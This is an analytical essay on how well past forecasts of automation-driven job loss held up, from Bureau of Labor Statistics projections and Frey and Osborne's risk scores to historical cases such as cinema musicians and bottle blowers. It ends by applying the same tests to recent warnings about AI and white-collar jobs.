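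The Bureau's analysts then estimate what share of each industry's workers will belong to each occupation. To project an occupation's employment, they multiply its share in each industry by that industry's projected employment and add up the results. New technology affects the projections mostly through these shares, which the analysts adjust, giving a reason for each change. For example, they lowered the share of sales managers at car dealers because they expected online sales to reduce the need for showroom staff.

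Suppose car dealers employ 1 million people and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are sales managers. If analysts cut the share to 1.8 per cent but expect the industry to grow by 10 per cent, they project 19,800 sales managers. Technology has removed a tenth of the managers needed for a given number of staff, but the total falls by only 1 per cent. In the same way, the Bureau could expect offices to need fewer bookkeepers for a given number of staff in 1982 and still project more bookkeepers overall.

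The method also assumes steady economic growth and full employment in the final year, so it does not forecast slumps. The Bureau advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of the changes rather than the exact figures.

### The Bureau's record

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. He ran the Bureau's projections office, so he was judging his own office's work. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), also writing for the Bureau, called its projections for 1995 relatively accurate in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*. The Bureau correctly projected the direction of change for all nine major occupational groups, and its projections of their size were off by less than 10 per cent for eight of them.

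The Bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink between 2014 and 2024 in 86 per cent of cases (*Occupational Projections Evaluation*, 2026). This is only slightly better than the 82 per cent it would have scored by predicting growth every time, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. Most occupations grow when the economy does. Four groups shrank, and the Bureau had expected only two to do so.

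The Bureau also underestimated total growth. The average occupation grew by 12.9 per cent rather than the projected 6.5, which the Bureau attributes to the recoveries after the 2008 recession and the pandemic. To judge its projections apart from this error, the Bureau compares them with a simple rule that every occupation will keep its share of total employment. The projections' combined error was 17 per cent smaller than the rule's for the major groups, but only 7 per cent smaller for detailed occupations. The projections were more accurate than the rule for 475 occupations and less accurate for 345.

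The figures for office and administrative jobs suggest why the lead is so small. The rule assumes no change, so its error of 2.07 percentage points equals the change in the group's share of employment. The Bureau's analysts expected offices to need fewer people, but their error was still 1.44 points, so they foresaw only about 0.6 of a point, less than a third of the change.

Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) describes a harder test by the economist Maxim Massenkoff, who used a language model to turn 80 years of the Handbook's descriptions into numbers. Occupations that the Bureau expected to grow strongly did grow much more than the others. But its forecasts were not much better than assuming each occupation would grow as it had over the previous decade.

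The Handbook's reasoning was often sensible. In 1974 it predicted that large shopping centres would hold down the demand for truck drivers, since they need fewer deliveries than many small shops. In 1963 it predicted that airline jobs would grow more slowly because supersonic planes would let airlines carry more passengers without many more planes or staff. That forecast was wrong about the technology, as supersonic airliners never replaced ordinary ones.

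### When the previous decade was the better guide

Writers on automation in the 2010s tended to name the same occupations as examples. The Bureau's figures for 26 of them allow a direct comparison between its projections for 2008–18, the trend in 1999–2009 and the result. These seven show the main patterns:

| Occupation | Growth, 1999–2009 | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
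| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −0.5% | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |

The Bureau's projection came closer to the result in 13 of the 26 occupations, and the earlier trend came closer in the other 13. The trend has a slight advantage because it includes a year after the projection's starting point, and the two series do not count quite the same workers.

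Five of the occupations lost more than a fifth of their jobs, and for all five the earlier trend predicted the outcome better than the Bureau's forecast did. All had been shrinking before 2009, but the Bureau expected two of them to grow. One of those two was surgeons, whose job losses probably have more to do with how the survey classified doctors than with machines. Computer programmers are also a doubtful case, since employers may have renamed some of them software developers.

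Forecasts that extend past trends fail at turning points. The number of loan officers grew by nearly half in a decade and then shrank. The Bureau's forecast for loan officers was too optimistic, but much closer than one that extended the trend. A 2010 forecast that extended the trend in bank teller jobs would also have missed their decline.

The Bureau projected that total employment in these commonly named occupations would grow by 7.8 per cent, and it grew by 7.5 per cent. The total was accurate because large errors in both directions cancelled out, so it was little help to someone deciding whether to enter a particular occupation, such as reporting.

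### What a shrinking occupation meant for its workers

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used the old forecasts in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* to study how occupational decline affected workers. They matched 401 occupations in the 1986–87 Handbook with the 2018–19 edition and picked out those that had lost more than a quarter of their American jobs between 1984 and 2016, such as typists and drafters. They followed people who had held the equivalent jobs in Sweden in 1985, because Swedish records cover the whole population's earnings for decades.

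People may avoid an occupation that is expected to shrink, leaving it with workers who would have earned less anyway. Edin and colleagues therefore adjusted for the forecasts in the 1986–87 Handbook, which sorted occupations into five groups from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". They also adjusted for workers' age, education, earnings and other characteristics, to get closer to the effect of declines that workers could not have foreseen.

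The American forecasts correlated strongly with later changes in Swedish employment, but they missed a good deal. Even among workers in similar occupations and industries with similar forecasts, employment ended up roughly a fifth to a quarter lower in the occupations that declined.

Workers who started in those occupations lost 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, and the lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent. With the fullest set of comparisons, losses did not appear in the first five to ten years, and they were larger during recessions. As in the patent comparisons, part of the gap may reflect other workers' gains.

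The Swedish study found modest average losses, as did a noisier American comparison, although Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have kept them down. By 2013 a little over 70 per cent of all the workers in the study had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working, and the share was about 14 percentage points higher in the occupations that declined than in the others. A correct forecast that an occupation will lose a quarter of its jobs in 30 years is therefore weak evidence that the average person now doing it will be much poorer, though it is a more serious warning for the lowest paid.

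### Clerical jobs and the office computer

In the 1980s, two teams forecast clerical work to 2000, starting from the technology. *Technological change and employment* (1987) reported that clerical work had kept growing for three decades, although many people had expected computers to reduce it. According to Hunt and Hunt, clerical workers rose from just under one in ten employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980. In 1982 their number fell for the first time in about 25 years, leaving aside a break in the data in 1971. Microprocessors were entering offices at the time, but the country was also in its deepest recession since the 1930s.

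Leontief and Duchin used an input-output model, which calculates how much each industry must produce to meet a given level of final spending, based on a table of what industries buy from one another. They multiplied each industry's output by the labour it needed per unit to get the number of jobs in each occupation, lowering the labour figures to reflect how quickly they expected offices to adopt computers. They did not expect dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy adjusted smoothly, but in their rapid-adoption scenario clerical workers fell from 17.8 per cent of all jobs in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000.

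The official household survey counted about 16.4 million administrative support workers in 1983 and 18.7 million in 2000, while their share of employment fell from about 16.3 to 13.8 per cent. The survey changed its definition of clerical work in 1983, so the forecast and the result are not perfectly comparable, but the predicted and actual rates of decline can still be compared. Leontief and Duchin expected the share to fall by about 2 per cent a year, and it fell by about 1 per cent. Anyone who took their forecast as a warning that clerical jobs would disappear would have been wrong, since the number of these jobs grew by over 2 million.

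David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech (1985) estimated how much working time each group of office occupations in banking and insurance would need compared with 1980, and expected clerical jobs in both industries to shrink by 2000. This forecast is harder to score because banks also cut staff after the savings crisis, so a fall in their clerical jobs would be poor evidence about the effect of computers.

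Hunt and Hunt thought such forecasts relied on exaggerated claims about what office machines could do, and they were largely right about 2000. Clerical work lasted longer than the machines' abilities suggested because it was spread across the whole economy, including fast-growing industries. The losses came later, as they did for accounting clerks. The forecasters of the 1980s were therefore wrong about timing more than direction, but a clerk who changed career in 1986 because of them might have given up twenty years of steady work.

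### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known figure in this field comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. They did not use the Bureau's method because, they noted, it assumes normal technological progress and leaves out breakthroughs that still seem conjectural. That is a fair criticism, since projections built from past staffing patterns will be slow to reflect a sudden change.

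Their calculation had four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about. They marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
2. From the O*NET database they took nine measures of abilities that machines lacked. These covered dexterity and cramped workspaces, originality and artistic knowledge, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for others.
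3. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 marked occupations and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of computerisation.
4. They added up the jobs in every occupation that scored at least 0.7.

The researchers trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the researchers' judgements were consistent with the nine measures, but not that the judgements were right, because there were no outcomes to compare them with.

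The 47 per cent figure also depends on the cut-off, since it counts every job in an occupation that scored above 0.7 and none in the others. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, with roughly 1.5 million jobs, scored 0.69 and so were excluded.

Frey and Osborne's figure was an estimate of how many jobs consisted of tasks that computers could do. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any growth in demand. But it is partly understandable that readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses, because they also wrote that high-risk jobs could go "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and that computers were likely to replace most transport workers in a first wave.

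Read that way, the forecast would have come true only if the economy had lost 27 per cent of its jobs per decade for two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, holding 9 per cent of jobs, shrank by at least 25 per cent per decade.

### How the high-risk occupations fared

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with what happened to 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. They report these averages:

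| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Occupations that lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | 8 |

The low-risk occupations did better on average, so the scores had some value, but half of those occupations lost jobs too. The high-risk average depends heavily on fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. Without them, that average would be about −6 per cent, the same as for moderate risk. The averages also weight all occupations equally, regardless of size.

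The 70 occupations are also not typical of the labour market, because Broady and colleagues started from those that Microsoft's researchers had ranked highest and lowest for AI's usefulness. The period includes the pandemic, and many of the changes may be due to customer demand rather than machines.

Some high scores look like successful forecasts, such as the 0.99 for telemarketers, who lost 51 per cent of their jobs in those five years. But they had already lost 37 per cent between 1999 and 2009, long before anyone published a score, and an obvious reason is the national do-not-call list, which opened in 2003. The later losses fit the forecast but do not prove that automation caused them.

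Other evidence suggests that a job's tasks are a weak guide to its future size. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that how automated and repetitive an occupation was in 2005 was only weakly related to its growth over the next ten years. Ten of the occupations that writers commonly cited as threatened by robots and AI, including cleaners, fast-food workers and truck drivers, had 13.3 million jobs in 2008 and 15.2 million in 2018. They grew by 14 per cent, about twice the rate for all occupations.

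### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. The prediction is easy to check because it names an occupation and a deadline that has now passed.

Radiologists are scarcer than ever, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis, and that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, discuss the results with other doctors and sign the reports.

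Hinton was much closer to the truth about the technology. The College lists more than 500 imaging products that American regulators have cleared. They can flag urgent scans, spot possible tumours, measure organs and help draft reports. Many do only one narrow job, so their number does not prove that AI reads every kind of scan better than a radiologist. But AI did enter the work as he expected. His main mistake was to predict the future of the whole occupation from one of its tasks.

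The advice could also have done harm. An American radiologist needs four years of medical school and at least five more of training, so hospitals would have fewer radiologists now if students had followed the advice in 2016. A mistaken warning that jobs will disappear can cause a shortage of workers if enough people believe it.

### Truck drivers

Truck drivers were the other standard example in those years. Frey and Osborne put most transport and logistics workers in their first wave of automation, partly because companies were already developing driverless cars. Some writers counted three million American drivers at risk, but that figure included people who drive delivery vans. Fewer than two million drove heavy trucks in 2018, and some of those drove vehicles such as cement mixers, which don't run the long motorway routes that suit driverless trucks best.

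The number of heavy-truck drivers rose by 9 per cent between 2008 and 2018 and was about 2.2 million in 2024. Industrial truck operators, who drive vehicles such as forklifts, scored 0.93 on Frey and Osborne's scale, and their number grew by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The Bureau did not forecast transport jobs especially well either. In its reviews of 2002–12 and 2014–24, assuming that transport jobs would keep their share of employment was slightly more accurate than the Bureau's own projections.

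Radiologists kept their jobs after the machines arrived, but driverless trucks came later than the early warnings predicted. The first regular commercial service on American public roads began only in 2025, in Texas. The growth in drivers up to 2024 therefore does not show how many jobs will survive once the technology spreads. Frey and Osborne's prediction about truck drivers had not come true after ten years, but their "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it could still come true.

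## Which signals separated the cases

Frey and Osborne judged occupations by their tasks, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics relied mainly on past employment. The five checks and the leading indicators draw on more evidence than either, so they should predict better. One way to test this is to choose a date in each historical case before anyone knew the outcome, then answer every check using only information available then.

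### The checks side by side

In the table, a machine takes "most" of a job if it could do more than half of the job's working hours. It is "cheaper" if it already did work that buyers accepted at a lower cost. Demand could keep up if sales might plausibly grow as fast as the machine saved labour. Spreadsheets have two rows because they affected accountants and bookkeepers differently.

| Case and date | Share of the job | Machine cheaper? | Could demand keep up? | Skill taken | Bypass? | Early signs | What happened |
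|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, 1780 | most | yes | no | all | yes | local distress | gone within a lifetime |
| Hand-loom weaving, 1815 | most | on some cloth | yes | all | yes | falling pay | three-quarters gone by 1845 |
| Linotype, 1890 | most | unclear | unclear | disputed | no | none | trade grew until 1930 |
| Dial telephones, 1917 | most | in large cities | no | easy part | yes | none | young operators down 50–80% in each city |
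| Computer typesetting, 1965 | part | yes | no | expert part | no | none | trade collapsed |
| Cash machines, 1977 | most | unclear | unclear | easy part | no | none | tellers held on until about 2010 |
| Spreadsheets, 1983: accountants | part | yes | yes | easy part | no | none | grew |
| Spreadsheets, 1983: bookkeepers | most | yes | yes | easy part | partly | slowing growth | down 31% by 2018 |
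| Mobile banking, 2010 | most | yes | no | easy part | yes | branch closures | tellers down 38% by 2025 |
| Translation, 2010 | little | for rough use | yes | little | yes | none | grew, but more slowly |
| Translation, 2020 | most | yes | unclear | expert part | yes | lower rates | shrinking, too early to score |

The Linotype row was the hardest to fill in. Barnett (1926) reports in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* that the manufacturer had built only 235 machines for North America by the end of 1890, and that employers still hoped unskilled people could run them. Newspapers were buying ready-made columns of type because hand-setting cost so much, a hint of unmet demand. But few observers would have guessed that cheaper type would lead to much bigger newspapers.

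In the cash machine case, employment data gave no sign of trouble. Census Bureau figures show that the number of bank tellers rose from 135,000 in 1960 to 254,000 in 1970.

A case counts as a loss if headcount fell by more than a quarter within forty years, or has already fallen that much. Telephone operators are judged city by city. By this rule, six of the first ten rows are losses. The skill check is not scored because it concerns pay and who gets the work more than the number of jobs.

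| Basis for the forecast | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the job | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Demand | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypass | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Early signs | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting a loss every time | 6 | 4 | 0 |

No single check did much better than predicting a loss every time. With only ten cases, one or two more right answers could easily be luck.

The cost check did not separate the cases, because all these machines eventually became cheap enough to spread. It is useful for judging timing, as in 1966, when ALPAC's figures correctly showed that machine translation was not yet worth buying.

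Early signs score best, but they appear only once a change is under way. They gave no warning in 1917 or 1965, when the important machines had barely arrived. Where they appeared, they helped date the change better than the other checks. For example, bank branch closures overtook openings in 2010, just before teller numbers began to fall.

The task-share and bypass checks work better together. All four cases where the machine could do most of the job and people could also get the result without the old workplace were losses. Predicting a loss only when both conditions hold gets eight of the ten cases right with no false alarms, missing only the typesetters and the bookkeepers. Repeating the checks in the mid-1970s, when reporters' terminals began to feed the typesetting machines directly, would have caught the typesetters.

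Even correct warnings gave little indication of when jobs would disappear. The weavers who worried about the power loom in 1815 were right to, yet Britain had more hand-loom weavers in 1832 than in 1812.

### Elevator operators

A rule drawn from ten cases needs testing on others. The first is the elevator operator, who drove the car, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. According to The Health Care Blog, push buttons arrived in 1892, automatic doors in 1948 and the first elevator without an operator in 1950. That elevator did almost the whole job and passengers only had to press a button, so both checks pointed to job losses. The warning is also documented in a 1953 report, held by Pessimists Archive, of a Chicago union representing 4,000 operators and starters that campaigned against automatic elevators.

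The Census Bureau counted 97,000 elevator operators in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The rule was right about this rapid decline, but someone who had given the same warning when push buttons first appeared would have been wrong for half a century, because the number of operators nearly quadrupled between 1910 and 1950.

Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* blames the delay in replacing elevator operators on passengers, who took decades to get used to riding alone. That is probably only part of the reason. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an early push-button design that could serve only one passenger or group at a time. It suited private houses and small apartment buildings, but not busy office towers.

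Bessen found that only one of 271 occupations disappeared mainly because of automation, but that finding leaves out other losses. Fox News reports that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete, so about 14 per cent vanished in sixty years. The count also excludes occupations that shrank but survived, such as telephone operators.

### Cinema musicians

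Most cinemas in the 1920s employed between one and seven musicians to accompany silent films. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 140 sound machines in American cinemas in August 1927. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had sound. Both checks pointed to job losses, because a recording did the musicians' entire job in a cinema that showed only films, and one studio orchestra could serve every cinema in the country.

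The number of theatre musicians who paid a union levy on their earnings fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 two years later. The Bureau found that musicians who also played for live acts were safer, with no change in the largest theatres or in those that combined films with variety shows. This may overstate their safety, since theatre jobs for musicians in New York City fell by 53 per cent, and Variety (1928), the entertainment trade paper, reported that about 125 musicians in and around the city had lost their jobs.

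Replacing musicians with recorded sound saved big theatres a lot of money. Local 802 AFM's *Music history musicians vs the talkies*, an article by the New York musicians' union, puts the cost of sound equipment at $9,000 to $15,000 and a 15-piece orchestra at close to $50,000 a year, so the equipment would have paid for itself in two to four months. A small cinema with one pianist at $40 a week would have needed four to seven years, so its owner probably bought sound because audiences wanted it. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of sound film, cites a studio manager's estimate in 1929 that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before, but the extra ticket sales created no work for musicians.

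Some forecasts at the time were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. In September, the Waipawa Mail (1928), a New Zealand newspaper, carried a prediction that sound films would put 50,000 more American musicians out of work, over twice the number of theatre musicians the musicians' union later counted. Joseph Weber, the union's president, told members their hardship would be temporary. *The New York Times* agreed in April 1929, pointing to the orchestras that the new studios were hiring. But the studios in New York and Hollywood employed only 400 musicians in June 1930, according to a newspaper report headed *Talkie Victims*.

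Projectionists gained from sound film because a cinema now needed two licensed operators instead of one and a boy. Membership of their union, which also covered stagehands, rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. The Bureau found that the new operators were not displaced musicians.

None of this would have shown in the census, because its category for musicians and music teachers covers every kind of music work and includes people looking for a job. The count was 165,000 in 1930 and 167,000 in 1940.

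### Bottle blowers

The rule failed for American glass-bottle blowers. The Owens machine, which came into commercial use around 1905, sucked molten glass into its moulds and shaped the bottles without a skilled worker. Its makers said in 1906 that the labour for a gross (144) of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand. The machine therefore took over the blowers' whole job. The rule did not predict this because the machine was used in the same kind of glassworks and did not bypass the workplace.

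Barnett puts the number of skilled workers and apprentices making bottles at 10,000 in 1905. By 1924 there were fewer than 3,000 skilled and semi-skilled workers, including those who ran the automatic machines, although output had risen from 12 million gross to about 18 million.

Early signs were also misleading. Union factories employed 8,000 blowers and apprentices in 1905 and 9,627 in 1907, when workers were so scarce that the union let employers take on more apprentices. In 1909 they employed 7,005. In 1905 the union's president thought the machine would be good only for heavy bottles, but by 1915 it was also making small medicine bottles.

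The Linotype had also entered the existing workplace and taken most of the job, yet printers kept their work. The difference was that a Linotype operator needed nearly all of a hand compositor's skill, while the Owens machine ran at its own speed under attendants who earned 20 cents an hour. Blowers had been earning about seven dollars a day. The rule would catch the Owens case if it also predicted a loss when the machine leaves no use for the old skill. But that condition comes from a case the rule missed, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

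### Supermarket cashiers

Barcode scanners cut supermarket checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, according to a study by Basker that Bessen cites. So shops needed to sell only about 23 per cent more to keep their cashiers equally busy, and the number of cashiers has grown since scanners spread in the 1980s.

The bypass check gives no clear answer for self-checkout. Customers scan and pay for their own goods, much as telephone callers learned to dial, so they and the machine together do most of the cashier's job. But customers still come to the shop, where someone has to help with errors, check ages and watch for theft.

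The cashier case is unscored, partly because the warnings are vague. In *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Frey notes that millions of people work as cashiers and that Amazon Go shops have none, but he doesn't predict how many jobs will be lost or when. The total number of cashiers wouldn't settle the question either, because online shopping takes customers away from both staffed and unstaffed tills.

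Across thirteen scored cases, the combined rule is right ten times. All six losses it predicted happened, but it missed three others: typesetters, bookkeepers and bottle blowers. Predicting a loss every time would have been right nine times, with four false alarms. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding when to take a warning seriously than for deciding that a job is safe.

### Barnett's answer in 1926

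The economist Barnett asked a similar question a century ago. He compared printers, stonecutters and bottle blowers, and measured what he called the displacement of skill. A worker's skill was displaced if he could no longer sell it at the price it would have fetched without the machine, so Barnett counted blowers who kept working for less money as well as those who lost their jobs.

Barnett thought the damage depended on five things:

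1. how quickly the machine spread;
2. how easily workers could move to other work within the trade;
3. how much lower prices increased demand;
4. how many hand workers one machine operator replaced;
5. how useful the old skill was in running the machine or doing the work around it.

The last three are close to the demand, task-share and skill checks. Those checks omit his second factor, which matters a great deal to existing workers. When the semi-automatic bottle machine took over wide-mouthed bottles, the number of blowers in the trade kept growing. But many who had made those bottles could not make other kinds well enough, or would not move to the towns that made them, and newcomers filled the vacancies.

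Because one Linotype operator did the work of four hand compositors, Barnett calculated that the machines in use by 1904 could have replaced 36,000 compositors. The real loss was far smaller. In 15 New York printing offices, 293 machines reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two printers per machine, partly because printers ran the machines themselves. By 1900, newspapers that had installed Linotypes around 1895 generally employed as many printers as before.

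Stonecutters did much worse. A planing machine could do the work of about eight of them, and the price of Bedford limestone delivered in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913. Builders still did not use more stone, because concrete and terracotta were getting cheaper too. Barnett estimates that about half of the 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters had lost their place in the trade by 1915. The Chicago union stopped every planer in the city in June 1899, but only for about a year.

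The Owens machine had the largest effect per worker, with each attendant eventually producing as much as 18 hand blowers. Barnett concluded that the size and speed of the mechanical change usually mattered most. He argued that the amount of labour saved varies enormously between machines, while demand and workers' ability to move vary less, so the effects of a machine that saves a great deal of labour will tend to outweigh whatever might soften them.

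His four machines fit this conclusion, but American cotton weaving seems to contradict it, since the number of factory weavers grew while labour per yard fell by 98 per cent. The difference is explained by how fast sales grew compared with productivity. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose by about 3.5 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, while consumption rose by about 4.7 per cent. In bottle-making, output per skilled or semi-skilled worker rose by about 9 per cent a year between 1905 and 1924, and sales by only about 2 per cent. A forecaster should therefore compare how fast a machine is saving labour with how fast sales are growing, as well as estimating how much labour it will eventually save.

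### How far to trust the result

Anyone filling in a table like this already knows the outcomes and may unintentionally lean towards the right answers. Some of the checks are older than most of the cases, which is a partial safeguard. John A. Hobson, a British economist, wrote in the 1890s that halving a price might triple or quadruple sales of one product and raise sales of another by only 20 per cent. Barnett's list was published before seven of the eleven cases in the table. The bypass check lacks this safeguard because it was based on the typesetters and bank tellers, two of the cases it is used to sort. The three new scored cases are a better test of it, and it was right about two and wrong about one.

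The scoring also depends on choices such as geographic scale. The telephone row becomes a false alarm if it is judged nationally instead of city by city, because the Census Bureau counted 190,000 telephone operators across all industries in 1920 and 421,000 in 1970.

Thirteen cases are also very few. Six picked at random would all be losses about one time in twenty. That would be fairly good evidence for the combined rule if anyone had written it down beforehand, but the rule came from looking at ten of the thirteen cases. Schneider and Vipond recommend going further back for more examples, because recent decades offer few and the effects of automation in them are hard to separate from those of trade and offshoring. But older records are thinner, as the spinners' case showed.

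Another problem is that people remember dramatic losses, which biases the set of famous cases. A list drawn up at the time avoids some of this bias. *Unemployment in the United States* contains a statement from the early years of sound film that lists workers whom new methods had supposedly shut out of their crafts for good, including musicians, Morse telegraph operators, printers and carpenters. Census figures for 1930 and 1970 provide a rough check. The number of telegraph operators fell from 68,000 to 13,000, so that warning was right. The number of compositors fell only from 184,000 to 163,000, and there were a little over 900,000 carpenters in both years. The warning about musicians was right for cinemas. Two of the four warnings were therefore right, a worse record than the famous cases suggest, although printers did lose jobs later.

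Most of these workers faced more than one threat at once. Sound film reached cinemas just as the Depression began. In July 1931 a member of the British Parliament asked how far talking films were to blame for musicians' unemployment. The minister said that 4,478 musicians were registered as wholly unemployed but that she had no information on the cause, according to Hansard (1931), the official record of debates.

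Comparisons within a case help more than national totals. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities with and without dial telephones, and the Bureau could compare cinemas that showed only films with theatres that also had live acts. For the bottle blowers, the order of events is enough to rule out Prohibition as the cause of the decline. Prohibition closed the breweries and distilleries that bought many of their bottles, but it began only in 1920, and the number of skilled workers had already fallen to about 4,000 by 1917.

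## What the same tests say about AI

The most widely quoted warning about AI and jobs comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years.

### An end date for the forecast

Amodei addressed his warning to the American government, so it applies to the United States, and its five years end on 28 May 2030. He named two measures, the number of jobs and the unemployment rate. The occupation is harder to identify in the data because official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs. The nearest substitute is probably the number of people in their early twenties working in management, professional, sales and office occupations. He said "could" and gave no probability,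 so a scorer can judge the outcome but not how confident he was.

*The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in the newsletter Silicon Continent, reports that Amodei later gave the same range of one to five years on Fox News. Repeating a forecast this way can extend its deadline. His emphasis has also shifted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei expected people to expand whatever part of their job AI left them. By June he was suggesting that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. The 2025 statement is the best one to hold him to because it has clear numbers and the earliest date.

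The forecast combines a claim about certain jobs with a claim about the whole economy, and the jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10 per cent. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts about 62 per cent of American workers in knowledge work. If a fifth of them have entry-level jobs, half of those jobs come to about 6 per cent of all employment. Unemployment would then reach 10 per cent only if almost nobody who lost such a job, or failed to get one, found other work. To reach 20 per cent, entry-level jobs would have to make up half of all knowledge work, or the losses would have to spread much further.

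Half of entry-level jobs could disappear without any dismissals, because people leave these jobs quickly through promotion or a change of employer. If a third of entry-level workers move on each year, employers who cut hiring by about 60 per cent would have half as many of them after five years. Employers starting in December 2026 would have to cut hiring by about two-thirds to halve the number by May 2030. A scorer can watch for a drop in hiring of that size well before then.

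Amodei's own economists are more cautious. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The table combines its figures with those in Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
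| Share of tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Knowledge-work jobs | little change | about −4% | more than −20% |
| Unemployment | up 0.1 of a point | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. The model leaves out recessions and the further job losses that could follow if people who lose their jobs spend less, either of which could push unemployment higher. It also leaves out advances in robotics. Separately, in July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the model's builders, said he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

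Customer-service agents and software developers are good occupations on which to try the five checks, because AI companies have sold products for both.

### How much of the job AI can do

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents whole freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

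The score has risen very fast, but it doesn't measure the share of working hours, which the task-share check needs. It counts a near miss as a failure, even though a client could quickly repair it. It also leaves out the time clients would spend checking every project because they can't tell beforehand which 59 in 100 will fall short. If the share of hours were 41.3 per cent, customers would have to buy 70 per cent more to keep everyone busy.

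The index also leaves out much of what these two occupations do. Its freelance projects each have a brief and a finished product, whereas customer-service agents deal with a stream of people who may be angry or confused about what they need, and many developers maintain the same system for years.

For customer service, companies' own figures are more direct evidence. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. The assistant probably got the easier chats, which would make its share of the working hours smaller than two-thirds.

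In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said his company would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". He was roughly right about writing code. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes software engineers as now mainly checking and maintaining what AI writes. Suppose writing code took 40 per cent of a developer's hours, and checking the AI's code takes a quarter as long. The AI then saves 30 per cent of the developer's hours, and companies would need to produce 43 per cent more software to keep the same number of developers.

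McCrory notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any single occupation in the government's O*NET database. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that companies use AI for only a fraction of what it could do. Both findings suggest that whole jobs will not vanish soon. They are less reassuring about occupations shrinking, since dial exchanges also left telephone operators with some tasks.

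### What a mistake costs

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves about every three months, so a worker competing with AI on price alone who accepted half her pay would gain about three months. By contrast, low-paid hand weavers could have held off the power loom for about twenty years, and low rates protected American translators in 1966.

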